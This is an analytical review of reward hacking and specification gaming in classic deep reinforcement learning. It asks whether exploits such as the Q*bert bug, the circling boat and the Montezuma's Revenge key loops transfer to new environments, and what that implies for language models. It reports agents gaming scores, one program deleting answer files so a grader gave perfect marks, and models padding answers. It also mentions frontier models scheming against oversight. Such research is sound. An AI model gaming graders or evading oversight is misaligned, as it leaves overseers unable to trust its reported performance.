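# Glitch exploits in classic deep reinforcement learning and whether they transfer

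## What a glitch exploit is and what it means for one to transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that brought more reward. An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward through a bug or loophole instead of doing the intended task. People who work on language models usually call this reward hacking. It is also called specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose.

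The best-known exploits date from about 2016 to 2020, when researchers were training deep neural networks by reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. An Atari agent triggered a bug in Q\*bert and collected hundreds of thousands of points. These cases are now standard examples of optimisation going wrong, but researchers seldom checked whether the exploit would have worked in another game, on another level, or in the same game with slightly different timing.

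### States, actions, rewards and policies

An agent acts in an environment, which is a game, simulator or task with its own states, dynamics and reward rule. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of everything in a game, and the agent picks an action. The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action. The reward rule gives the agent a number, often zero. This repeats until the episode ends.

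*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of that move, and p is the distribution of starting states. A policy, π(a|s), is the agent's learned mapping from observations to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which might take in screen pixels and output joystick moves.

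These definitions do not include the intended task. Suppose that finishing a course earns 100 points and ends the episode, while a cluster of targets earns 10 points per pass and reappears every 20 steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, circling the targets earns about 500 points, so the best policy is to circle. That policy is best only for this R and T. If the targets stopped reappearing, the same circling would earn 10 points. An environment-bound exploit is one that stops working when the states, dynamics or reward rule differ from those where it was found.

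Researchers in these years had little chance to notice such dependence, because they usually tested an agent in the environment where they had trained it. Kirk and colleagues point out that the two standard benchmarks, Atari games and the MuJoCo physics simulator, evaluate a policy in exactly the environment it trained in. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, researchers have long used separate test data. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes the difference to the difficulty of solving even the training problem well.

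The benchmarks also had a different purpose. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of the standard Atari platform, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether one algorithm could learn many games. They recommended tuning its settings on some games and testing it on others, but the algorithm would still train from scratch in each test game. They thought evaluating agents on entirely new problems would be ideal but impractical. They also noticed that in some games an agent could maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards, but they kept score as their measure because it was the most common one. This is defensible for comparing algorithms because, as Krakovna and colleagues say, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole if the aim is to see how well the algorithm pursues a given objective.

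An agent's ordinary skills can also fail to transfer. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed catastrophically on the eleventh. If an exploit fails on a new level, the failure may therefore show nothing specific to exploits unless the agent's ordinary skills still work there.

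### Bugs and scoring loopholes

Some exploits rely on a bug, where the program does something its makers did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm (a search that breeds and mutates candidate solutions) used to design a way of stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. It produced solutions with a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and was recorded as zero, so a catastrophic landing was scored as a perfectly gentle one.

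Other exploits rely on a scoring loophole, where the program works as built but the score is a poor measure of the task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. The circling boat also exploited a loophole, while the Q\*bert agent, like the aircraft, exploited a bug. In the formal terms above, a bug is usually a flaw in T and a loophole a flaw in R.

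*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, some of them exploits and some genuine successes. It divides the exploits in much the same way and adds a practical test: a flawed reward needs a new reward rule, and a flawed environment needs a repair. Dharna and colleagues call the line between the two fuzzy, as one of their cases shows. Agents training on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, which raised the reward. The researchers responded by changing the area's boundary. Dharna and colleagues say that if the researchers had penalised the handover instead, the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting the reward.

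Calling something a bug also requires knowing what the makers intended. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind maintains the best-known public list of exploits, *Specification Gaming Examples*. In one entry, an agent used an emulator flaw to make a key reappear in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, though according to the entry this may have been a feature of the game.

Some people discussing the list have applied the term "reward tampering" to bugs like the one in Q\*bert. Krakovna and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an agent that manipulates the physical representation of its objective, such as the reward function stored on a computer.

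The distinction matters for transfer because the two kinds of fault are in different places. A bug carries over to any environment that reuses the faulty code, while a loophole carries over with the scoring rule, provided that an agent can still exploit it in the new environment. Dharna and colleagues think the boat agent would probably not have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon, but they did not test this.

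### Three meanings of transfer

The claim that an exploit transfers can be about a trained policy, the environments, or the agent's general tendencies. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

For a policy, transfer means zero-shot transfer, which is running a trained policy in a new environment with no further training. Researchers freeze the network, change the environment, and see whether the policy still earns the exploit's reward. Kirk and colleagues insist on no further training because much other work called transfer learning lets the agent practise in the new setting.

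An exploit can fail to transfer for two reasons. The policy may make the same moves but earn no reward, in which case the exploit was environment-bound. Or the exploit may still work, but the screen looks different and the network no longer produces the right moves. A drop in total score could come from either, so someone has to check separately whether the exploit is still available.

In one sense, an exploit transfers if the same trick exists in another environment and another agent can learn it there. We can call this rediscovery. Dharna and colleagues report that a simulated humanoid, once researchers removed the rule ending a trial after a fall, dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips with its feet barely touching. Years earlier, a different algorithm had found a gait in which a six-legged robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Neither learner inherited anything from the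 other. Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign that exploits are not peculiar to one optimisation method, which seems right. The resemblance is evidence that similar opportunities for exploits recur in the tasks people build, but it doesn't show what either trained policy would have done in the other robot's body.

Transfer can also be partial. An agent that trains in one game and then practises in a second might learn the second game's exploit faster than an untrained agent would. A zero-shot test would not detect this.

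The remaining claim is that training has made the agent more inclined to look for tricks, including tricks unlike the ones it has already found. This question arises for language models, but hardly for a network that starts from random weights and learns a single game, since that network never faces a second task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, cites a comparison of two DeepSeek models on a benchmark of exploits in tool use. The base model, V3, used exploits at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. The survey treats this as only suggestive, because the rates come from one model family under one protocol.

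An agent's inclination to exploit glitches is also hard to infer from its behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants detectable loopholes in test environments, warns that a weaker model may trigger a planted bug by accident and that an agent may open a forbidden file out of curiosity. A count of triggered bugs therefore includes bugs the agent hit by accident as well as those it looked for.

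### What an exploit can depend on

How far an exploit could travel depends on what has to stay the same for it to pay. From narrowest to widest:

- A memorised action sequence. The standard Atari platform originally started each game identically and responded identically to identical inputs, so an agent could replay a good series of moves and ignore the screen. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm built to do this, the Brute. Its average score on the game Asterix was 6,909, and only 308 when each step carried a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. (The Brute learned afresh under the new rule, so the drop is a measured failure of the method, not a zero-shot test of an old sequence.)
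- A place in one level. In one room of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent carrying a key can jump from a rope to the platform with the rolling skull, lose the key and collect an unintended reward, as *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) documents. The room recurs in every level, and so does the bug.
- A game or physics engine. Lehman and colleagues describe robots in a video game that evolved a wiggle for walking up walls, thanks to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine.
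- An opponent's weakness. In a student tournament of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player made moves so far away that rival programs ran out of memory and crashed.
- A scoring rule or grader used by many tasks. A grader is the program or model that scores an attempt at a task and so supplies the reward. One evolved program deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which the grader gave perfect marks to it and to its competitors.

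Graders matter more in work on language models, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats exploits of graders as a separate class. Dharna and colleagues retell an early case in which a team at OpenAI over-trained a language model against a grader for positive sentiment. The model steered the story to a wedding party from every prompt tested, though all the prompts came from fiction.

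An exploit can depend on several things at once. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced an algorithm for games where rewards are rare, reports a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that players call the treasure room curse. A specific series of actions keeps the agent in the treasure room indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The exploit depends on the actions, the room and the game, and changing any of them should stop it from working. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the best trajectory used the curse. The researchers discarded those trajectories before the stage that turns a brittle trajectory into a policy that can cope with noise. This was sensible for their purposes, since the bug inflated scores, but it means the experiment never measured whether the curse would have worked under noise.

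A glitch can be specific to one version of a game. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that the research version of Montezuma's Revenge has a bug, absent from the original, that stops an agent on its last life from going on to the next level. This bug hinders the agent rather than earning it points, but a profitable bug could also be limited to one version.

### What the collections record

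Most of what people know about these exploits comes from collections of anecdotes. Krakovna's list, which had about 60 entries by April 2020, draws on earlier lists and submissions through a public form, and it mixes reinforcement learning with evolutionary algorithms and other methods. Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. These collections are good evidence that a kind of exploit can happen but very poor evidence of how often, because people send in what surprised them and have no reason to report agents that did the task properly or failed in dull ways.

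They are even weaker on transfer. Krakovna's list has columns for the title, description, video, authors and source, but none for results in another environment, and almost none of the descriptions mention such a test. One that comes close concerns digital organisms, which are self-copying programs. A researcher wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating there. When he randomised the inputs, replication rates still rose gradually, because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time and so passed the test by chance.

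The researcher changed the environment, and the outcome is on record. But evolution continued throughout, so the anecdote describes a population finding a new trick after the old one started working less well. In most repairs in the collections, someone similarly closes the loophole, trains again, and reports what the new agent does. A zero-shot test would have required running the old policy unchanged in the repaired environment.

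## Three views of what the record shows

People who have looked at the same exploits disagree about what to conclude from them. Most of the disagreement is among three positions: the environment-bound view, the shared-flaw view and the weak-evidence view. Each is easier to assess as a list of premises, because the evidence supports some premises much better than others. Most of the writers below accept only part of an argument, so it matters which premises each one accepts.

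### The environment-bound view

1. An optimiser keeps whatever raises the score in the program it runs in, including behaviour that relies on the program's errors.
2. Those errors are peculiar to that program. Other games and simulators, and the physical world, do not contain them.
3. The trained policy is a set of responses to one environment's observations. It contains no general idea of cheating that could suggest a different trick somewhere else.
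4. So when the environment changes, the exploit stops paying and the agent has nothing to put in its place.

Support for premise 1 comes from robotics. An algorithm that designs a robot's gait may need thousands of trials, which run faster in simulation than on hardware, so researchers often optimise in simulation and copy the best result to the robot. It then tends to work badly, a problem they call the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, explain that optimisation algorithms have "no reason to avoid exploiting" whatever a simulator models badly if doing so raises the score. Most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools are unreliable and avoid those parts, but the algorithm does not. Mouret and colleagues add that the best solutions in simulation are often fast, unstable movements that rely heavily on unrealistic effects, which implies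 that harder optimisation can make transfer worse.

Their remedy is to map where the simulator goes wrong. They suppose that a simulator can be accurate for some behaviours and wrong for others, and they define a transferability function that uses a description of a behaviour to score how closely its simulation matches reality. The algorithm estimates this function from a few trials on the real robot, then searches for behaviours that do well on both performance and transferability. The estimate can be crude. For example, robots that hit the ground in many simulators jump unrealistically high, and a simple height threshold would catch this.

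That example fits premise 2 poorly, because an error found in many simulators is not peculiar to one. Mouret and colleagues compare simulation with reality, but most simulators can share the same error. Their account therefore gives good reason to expect simulator exploits to fail on real robots, but little reason to expect them to fail in a second simulator that approximates ground contact in the same way.

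Some safety researchers have conceded part of premise 2. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on a learned model of what people want, distinguishes reward gaming, where the reward function wrongly rewards bad behaviour, from tampering with the reward process itself. It calls the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and says tampering may not be a problem in practice if programmers follow good design principles, such as avoiding buffer overflows (where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory). It says that a better reward model solves reward gaming in principle, but that whether this works in practice is arguably among the biggest open questions.

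Premise 3 is an interpretation of the evidence that Mouret and colleagues do not discuss. It seems plausible for a network that started from random weights and saw one game, since its training rewarded using a particular loophole but not learning a general concept of loopholes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of open safety problems, similarly observes that to the agent, a bug is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. An agent that does not distinguish bugs from rules has no concept of cheating that it could apply in other environments.

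Nobody cited so far defends the whole argument, and two of the clearest statements of its general idea come from people who reject it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reader who finds simulator bugs amusing but irrelevant to the real world, which has none. *Concrete Problems* considers the view that individual exploits have little in common and show only that particular designers chose bad objectives. The replies to these two views make up much of the opposing argument.

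### The shared-flaw view

1. An exploit pays because the people who specified the task assumed something false, either about the reward or about how the environment works.
2. Such mistakes have general causes, so the same kinds of flaw turn up in many tasks, including real ones.
3. Sometimes many environments contain the very same flaw, because they share code, a scoring rule or a grader.
4. An exploit works wherever its flaw is present, and an agent that trains across environments with a shared flaw can learn to exploit it in all of them.
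5. Most of the agents behind the famous exploits trained in one environment each. Their exploits stayed put because nothing in training favoured tricks that worked more widely.

The first view comes from Krakovna and colleagues, who argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. Their example is a simulated robot that was learning to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward, so they treat a physics bug in the simulator and a badly chosen reward as the same kind of mistake. In the robot's case, the designers relied on a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and the agent exploited it.

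They then apply the point to a system that optimises real traffic. Its designers might assume, probably without thinking about it, that the software running the roads has no bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently clever agent could find one. Designers wrongly take many things for granted about the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues expect more such errors as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

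One example in *Concrete Problems* is a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve a circuit to keep time. The circuit instead evolved into a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The false assumption was presumably that nothing outside the circuit mattered. The case also suggests how narrow an exploit of a real-world flaw can be, since the circuit would probably fail if someone moved the computer, though this is an inference.

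For premise 2, *Concrete Problems* lists six causes, none of them specific to one game. An agent often perceives only part of what its goal concerns, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. A workable hack is more likely to exist when the agent and its available strategies are more complicated. A learned reward function may give absurdly high values to a few odd inputs. A measure that normally tracks the goal may stop tracking it under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law), so a robot judged by how much bleach it uses could pour the bleach down the drain. Some objectives reinforce themselves, as when a system shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular. Finally, something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough access could interfere with it.

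The boat race gives a mathematical example. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that should guide the agent towards the goal, although in this case the points came from the game's own scoring. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, which means that the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

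F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Take γ = 1. A boat that circles back to the state it started from gains and loses the same total amount of Φ, so the lap earns no bonus. The targets in the boat race paid a positive amount on every lap. Any game with bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly on a closed loop invites the same trick, whatever its code or graphics.

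Several writers generalise in this way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which reported the boat, concludes from this one game that safe AI systems will require algorithms that do not try to subvert their environments. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts two very different cases under one heading: a drone that collects reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low, and a language model that writes long explanations because the model that scores it associates length with quality. The text cites a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward, and reports that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

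Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argues more broadly that misalignment, by which he means a system pursuing goals that its designers did not want, does not depend on a particular training method. He cites failures in the boat agent, which learned by reinforcement, in GPT-3, which learned by predicting text, and in ChatGPT, which learned by predicting text and then had further training that included human feedback. He also argues that the boat did not circle for lack of ability, because racing is easier than finding the exact movements that maximise the score. A weaker agent might have failed to find the loop and raced as intended.

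All this supports premises 1 and 2 well, but those premises are about kinds of flaw, and the conclusion is about exploits. Two reward functions can both be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues without sharing a single exploit. The sliding robot and the imagined traffic system both exploit a false assumption, but nothing the robot learned about its legs would help it break into road software. The failure-of-abstraction argument is therefore a reason to expect new agents to find their own exploits in new tasks. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim that a trained policy would carry its exploit to a new task. They also do not explain why the old exploits did not transfer, so premise 5 is an interpretation of the evidence.

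Dung gives an example that complicates premise 4. He points out that if the targets in the boat race had been in different places, the best way to collect points might have been to finish the race, just not as fast as possible. The scoring rule would have had the same fault, but circling would no longer have been the way to exploit it. Someone who holds the shared-flaw view could answer that the layout was part of the flaw. But if a flaw includes everything the exploit needs, then "an exploit works wherever its flaw is present" is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. The claim is only worth testing if someone can identify the flaw without first checking whether the exploit works.

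### The weak-evidence view

1. Agents that learned one game from scratch could transfer almost nothing to new environments, competent play included.
2. So their exploits would have failed to transfer whether or not exploits are especially tied to their environments.
3. Language models bring to each task a knowledge of language and code, and often training on many other tasks, which the game agents lacked.
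4. So the game record should barely change what anyone expects of language models, for better or worse.

The argument as a whole is one reading of the evidence, though some people hold parts of it. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 by ordinary probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary skills fail in 90% of new environments. If exploits transfer as well as ordinary skills do, an exploit has a 90% chance of failing in the next environment. If exploits never transfer, it has a 100% chance. Someone who gave these two hypotheses equal odds and then saw one exploit fail should raise the probability of "never" from 50% to about 53%. If ordinary skills failed only 20% of the time, the same failure should raise it to about 83%. The failures on new levels that Cobbe and colleagues saw fit premise 1, but "almost nothing" is a strong claim, and the answer may depend on the game and on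 what is changed.

*Defending Alignment*, by Svarc, offers some support for Premise 3. It responds to an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that current alignment methods do not inspire confidence. Their argument targets reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that human raters prefer, and part of their evidence is the list of exploits that Krakovna maintains. Svarc objects that the list covers a range of methods, many of them quite different from those developers use to train frontier models. According to Svarc, half of the examples are older than reinforcement learning from human feedback, and many involve no reinforcement learning at all.

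He also sketches a reply his opponents could make. The variety of methods on the list might itself be a reason to worry, because if one technique after another has produced systems that exploit their objectives, the next will probably do so too. He calls this a pessimistic meta-induction, after an argument in the philosophy of science that past theories' failures are a reason to distrust present ones. He thinks this reply would need further development to work.

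In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues did not take up the suggestion. They pointed instead to newer findings from frontier models, such as scheming against oversight and pretending to have accepted new values. This is a reasonable defense of their conclusion about alignment, but it doesn't answer Svarc's view of the old examples. Scheming against oversight also differs from exploiting a faulty score, so the newer findings don't settle whether exploits transfer.

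Dung is otherwise close to the shared-flaw view, but he concedes in a footnote that his points about reward hacking do not carry over straightforwardly to systems trained without reinforcement learning. This does little to weaken his argument about language models, since developers do train them with reinforcement learning, as he says of ChatGPT. But it does show that two systems can both be misaligned in his sense through different mechanisms.

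Exploits are only part of the record of reinforcement learning in games, which is another reason for caution. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that reward hacking was hardly a concern in successes such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, because it was easy to build versions of many games that an agent could not hack. The rules of a board game determine exactly who has won. If the commenter is right, how often game agents cheated depended a good deal on which games researchers chose, and neither the exploits nor the clean successes are a fair sample of what happens on tasks where nobody can write down an exact test of success.

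Premise 4 goes too far in one respect. The game record may be weak evidence about what an agent takes from one task to another, but it is stronger evidence about the people who write the tasks. Designers using many methods, in many domains, specified objectives that a search process could satisfy in unintended ways, and some of the causes listed in *Concrete Problems* apply to any designer. This part of the pessimistic meta-induction is sound, and it gives some reason to expect exploitable flaws in language-model tasks. It gives almost no reason to expect that a model that has found one flaw will be better at finding the next.

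### Four questions on which the views part

The three views differ on whether exploits failed to transfer more often than ordinary skill did. On the environment-bound view, exploits should have failed far more often, because a change of environment usually removes the error but leaves much of the task intact, such as the walls and enemies in a new level. On the shared-flaw view, exploits should have failed more often than ordinary skill where the change removed the flaw, and about equally often where the flaw survived. If the weak-evidence view is right, both failed so often that any difference is small. To find out, researchers would have to put the same policy through the same change and score the exploit and the ordinary play separately.

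The three views also differ on what each exploit depended on. The environment-bound view predicts that each depended on one program's bug, one place or one exact sequence of moves. The shared-flaw view predicts that exploits vary widely in what they depend on, with some working throughout a game engine or in every task that uses a given scoring rule. The weak-evidence view makes no prediction about the flaws themselves, but it does predict that the networks depended on incidental features such as the look of the screen, so an exploit could fail even in an environment where the bug was still exploitable.

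The views also differ on the effect of training an agent on many environments at once. Robotics has two versions of this idea. In 1997 Jakobi proposed hiding the badly modelled parts of a simulator in an "envelope of noise", so that the algorithm could not rely on them. Domain randomisation, a later and more general technique, trains a policy on many copies of a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random. Under the environment-bound view, such training should remove exploits, because a trick that works in one copy fails in the others. Under the shared-flaw view, it should remove only exploits of flaws that vary between copies, and select for exploits of flaws that all the copies share.

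If honest play earns 10 points in every environment, and an exploit earns 100 points where its flaw exists and nothing elsewhere, the exploit scores higher on average only when more than a tenth of the environments have the flaw. This comparison assumes that the policy must do the same thing everywhere. A policy that can tell the environments apart could exploit the flawed ones and play honestly in the others, so even a rare flaw would raise its average score.

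The designer's choice of what to vary also matters, because the agent can use anything that stays constant. Mouret and colleagues complain that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy. *Concrete Problems* warns of a similar problem with combining several reward functions to make hacking harder, since some bad behaviour may affect all of them in a correlated way. The weak-evidence view predicts that varied training makes all skills transfer better, including any exploits that survive it, though it does not predict which exploits will survive. On this view, agents trained this way are therefore better evidence about language models than the famous single-game agents are.

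The last question is whether the tasks used to train language models share flaws. On the environment-bound view they mostly should not, because each coding problem or test suite has its own loopholes, which engineers can repair one at a time. The shared-flaw view predicts that they do, especially where one grader scores many tasks. If a reward model favours length, as in the example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then padding an answer raises its score on almost every prompt. The weak-evidence view predicts that the game record will not help answer this question and that researchers will have to examine language models directly.

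On this view, the answer should also depend on what the model was like before training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the GPT-OSS models generalize hacking across coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models do. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* leaves open whether its models learned to seek apparent success in general or only on tasks close to their training. Hacking can spread from task to task because the tasks share a flaw or because the model has a general tendency to look for flaws, so researchers who observe the spread still have to determine which caused it.

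## Atari exploits when the same game is changed slightly

Atari games are useful for testing whether exploits fail more often than ordinary skill, because a researcher can delay the start of a game, add noise to the controls or switch to another built-in version while leaving nearly everything else the same. One famous exploit, in Q\*bert, has a known success rate for a single frozen network over 30 games.

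### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours to finish a level while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, an algorithm from the 1970s that is much simpler than the usual method, gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each weight in the network.

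Each round starts from one set of about 1.7 million weights, θ. The algorithm makes 798 copies, adds different random noise ε to each, and has each copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves θ towards the best 50:

θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀),

where σ sets the size of the noise and the w's are larger for better-ranked copies. The famous Q\*bert agent therefore belongs to deep reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. Its policy is a deep network that learned from reward, but it learned by mutation and selection.

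One of the resulting policies collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. When an enemy is right next to it, the agent jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill brings enough points to earn a new one, and the cycle repeats. This looks like a scoring loophole, since nothing in the game has to malfunction. It depends on the enemy's habit of following, the value of the kill and the score at which the game awards a life, so changing any of these should end it. A small change in timing probably would not, because the policy responds to where the enemy is. Both predictions are inferences, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues report no such test.

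The other policy found a bug. It completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game then fails to advance to the second level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million within the 25,000-step limit.

To measure how often it worked, they had the same network play 30 test games. The games differed only in their starting conditions, because each ran for a random number of steps, up to 30, before the network took over. The network scored low in 22 of the 30 games.

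The average they report, 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, is not a typical score for any of these games. Suppose the eight successful games each scored H and the other 22 each scored L. With p = 8/30,

mean = L + p(H − L) and standard deviation = (H − L)√(p(1 − p)).

The reported figures then give an H of about 980,000 and an L of about 2,000. (Dividing by 29 instead of 30 when calculating the standard deviation gives about 970,000 and 6,500.) Real scores would have varied within each group, but the two figures are consistent with a network that either triggered the bug or did badly. A second network from the same experiment averaged 16,673, so the network with the exploit seems to have played rather poorly when it didn't trigger the bug.

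The training games began with the same kind of random delay, so these 22 measured failures show that the exploit was unreliable under its training conditions, not that it failed to transfer to a new environment. It survived training anyway because, even with the failures, its average score of 263,242 was about 16 times what the next-best network scored. Each mutated copy also played only one game per round, so a copy that triggered the bug by luck ranked as high as one that could trigger it every time.

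Ordinary play in Q\*bert was steadier. The second network's scores had a standard deviation of 6, and three networks trained with a different evolution strategy averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300, each with no variation. The comparison is weak because Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run baited enemies, so it may have been one of the steady ones. The delay may also make little difference early in the game, in which case it did not test the steady networks.

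The Q\*bert exploit was fragile, but in other games, policies that used no exploit were about as erratic. The best Breakout network averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158. It had learned the good strategy of opening a hole in the wall and sending the ball through, yet it lost almost at once from some starts. One Pong network won every game 21–0, while another trained with the same settings averaged a lead of 11.2 points with a standard deviation of 17.8.

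### Memorised moves and sticky actions

Delaying the start is a mild change, because once the agent begins to act, the game still responds to the same moves in the same way every time. Machado and colleagues object to such tests for this reason, and remark that in some games, such as Q\*bert, an agent can exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They learned of the Q\*bert example through a private communication and published it before the evolution-strategy paper appeared, so they may have meant a different bug.

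They recommend a stronger test called sticky actions, the same 25% chance of repeating the previous action that they used against the Brute. This should only slightly lower the score of a policy that reacts to the screen, because the agent can correct itself at the next step, but it should greatly lower the score of a policy that needs exact timing. If a bug requires n changes of action, each on exactly the right frame, the whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.75ⁿ, which is 24% for five changes, 6% for ten and 0.3% for twenty. The enemy-baiting loop should be affected much less, because a jump one frame late usually still works.

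The Brute algorithm stores each history of actions and observations as a branch of a tree, along with its reward. In a deterministic game, one visit is enough to determine a branch's value. The algorithm replays the best branch so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, under different rules, it beat the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

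Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses the screen to estimate how much future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. They trained on 50 million frames and averaged the scores from the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, exact controls | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact controls | DQN, sticky actions |
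|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The clearest measured case of a small change ruining memorised play but not DQN's comes from Asterix and Space Invaders, the two games where the Brute had beaten DQN by memorising. After the change, the Brute kept 4% of its score on Asterix and 10% on Space Invaders, while DQN kept 89% and 102%.

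The table is still far from a test of an exploit. The Brute earns its points by playing the game, and it takes advantage of the platform's determinism, not a fault in Asterix. The table is also not a zero-shot test, because both algorithms trained afresh with sticky actions.

Ordinary play can also get worse when the rules change. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) retrained Rainbow, a descendant of DQN with six improvements, under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, on a scale where 100% is the human world record. The new rules added sticky actions, hid the loss of a life from the agent during training, and made it choose from all 18 joystick actions in every game, so the noise from sticky actions may account for only part of the fall.

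An agent may still be able to learn a behaviour under noise even if replaying it under noise fails. The algorithm in *First return, then explore* first searches a game with exact controls and records its best sequences of moves, which are as brittle as the Brute's. It then trains a network on those sequences with sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the recorded sequences averaged 24,758 points and the trained networks averaged 43,791, but in Gravitar the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588. A bug that needs frame-perfect timing would presumably be among the hardest to relearn this way, though this too is an inference.

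In *First return, then explore*, the search reached 999,975 points on Q\*bert with exact controls, while the best published result with sticky actions was 26,172. One would expect roughly this gap if the search had found a million-point bug that noise makes unreachable. However, the paper does not give the cause, the search also passed 998,000 in six other games, and the researchers did not put Q\*bert through the second stage. The gap therefore should not be counted as a measured failure of the exploit.

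### Bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge has several known bugs, found in more than one piece of software. An agent on the standard platform interacts with the original game program, an emulator that imitates the Atari console, and a library that passes screens and rewards to the agent. A bug in the game program should appear on any platform that runs the program, while a bug in the library lasts only until someone patches it.

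Most of the tricks that gain points involve keys, which are scarce. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the first level has 24 rooms and four keys. To finish it, the player must collect at least three keys, save two of them until the third-to-last room, and pass through at least 15 rooms.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent from one recorded game that scored 71,500 points. They recorded it with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent beat their score, mainly by picking up more diamonds. It also took a different route at one point because enough time had passed for a key to reappear. Krakovna's list attributes the key's reappearance to an emulator flaw, but Salimans and Chen call it a feature of the game that they had not known about. If they are right, using the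 key was legitimate play and the case does not belong on a list of exploits.

The key causes more trouble when combined with the bug in the rolling-skull room, which lets the agent trade a key for an unintended reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* points out that the agent can go back for the reappeared key and repeat the trick indefinitely, so it stays in the same level and stops exploring. A later level has the same bug, but the loop may not work there because it also needs a key that reappears within reach.

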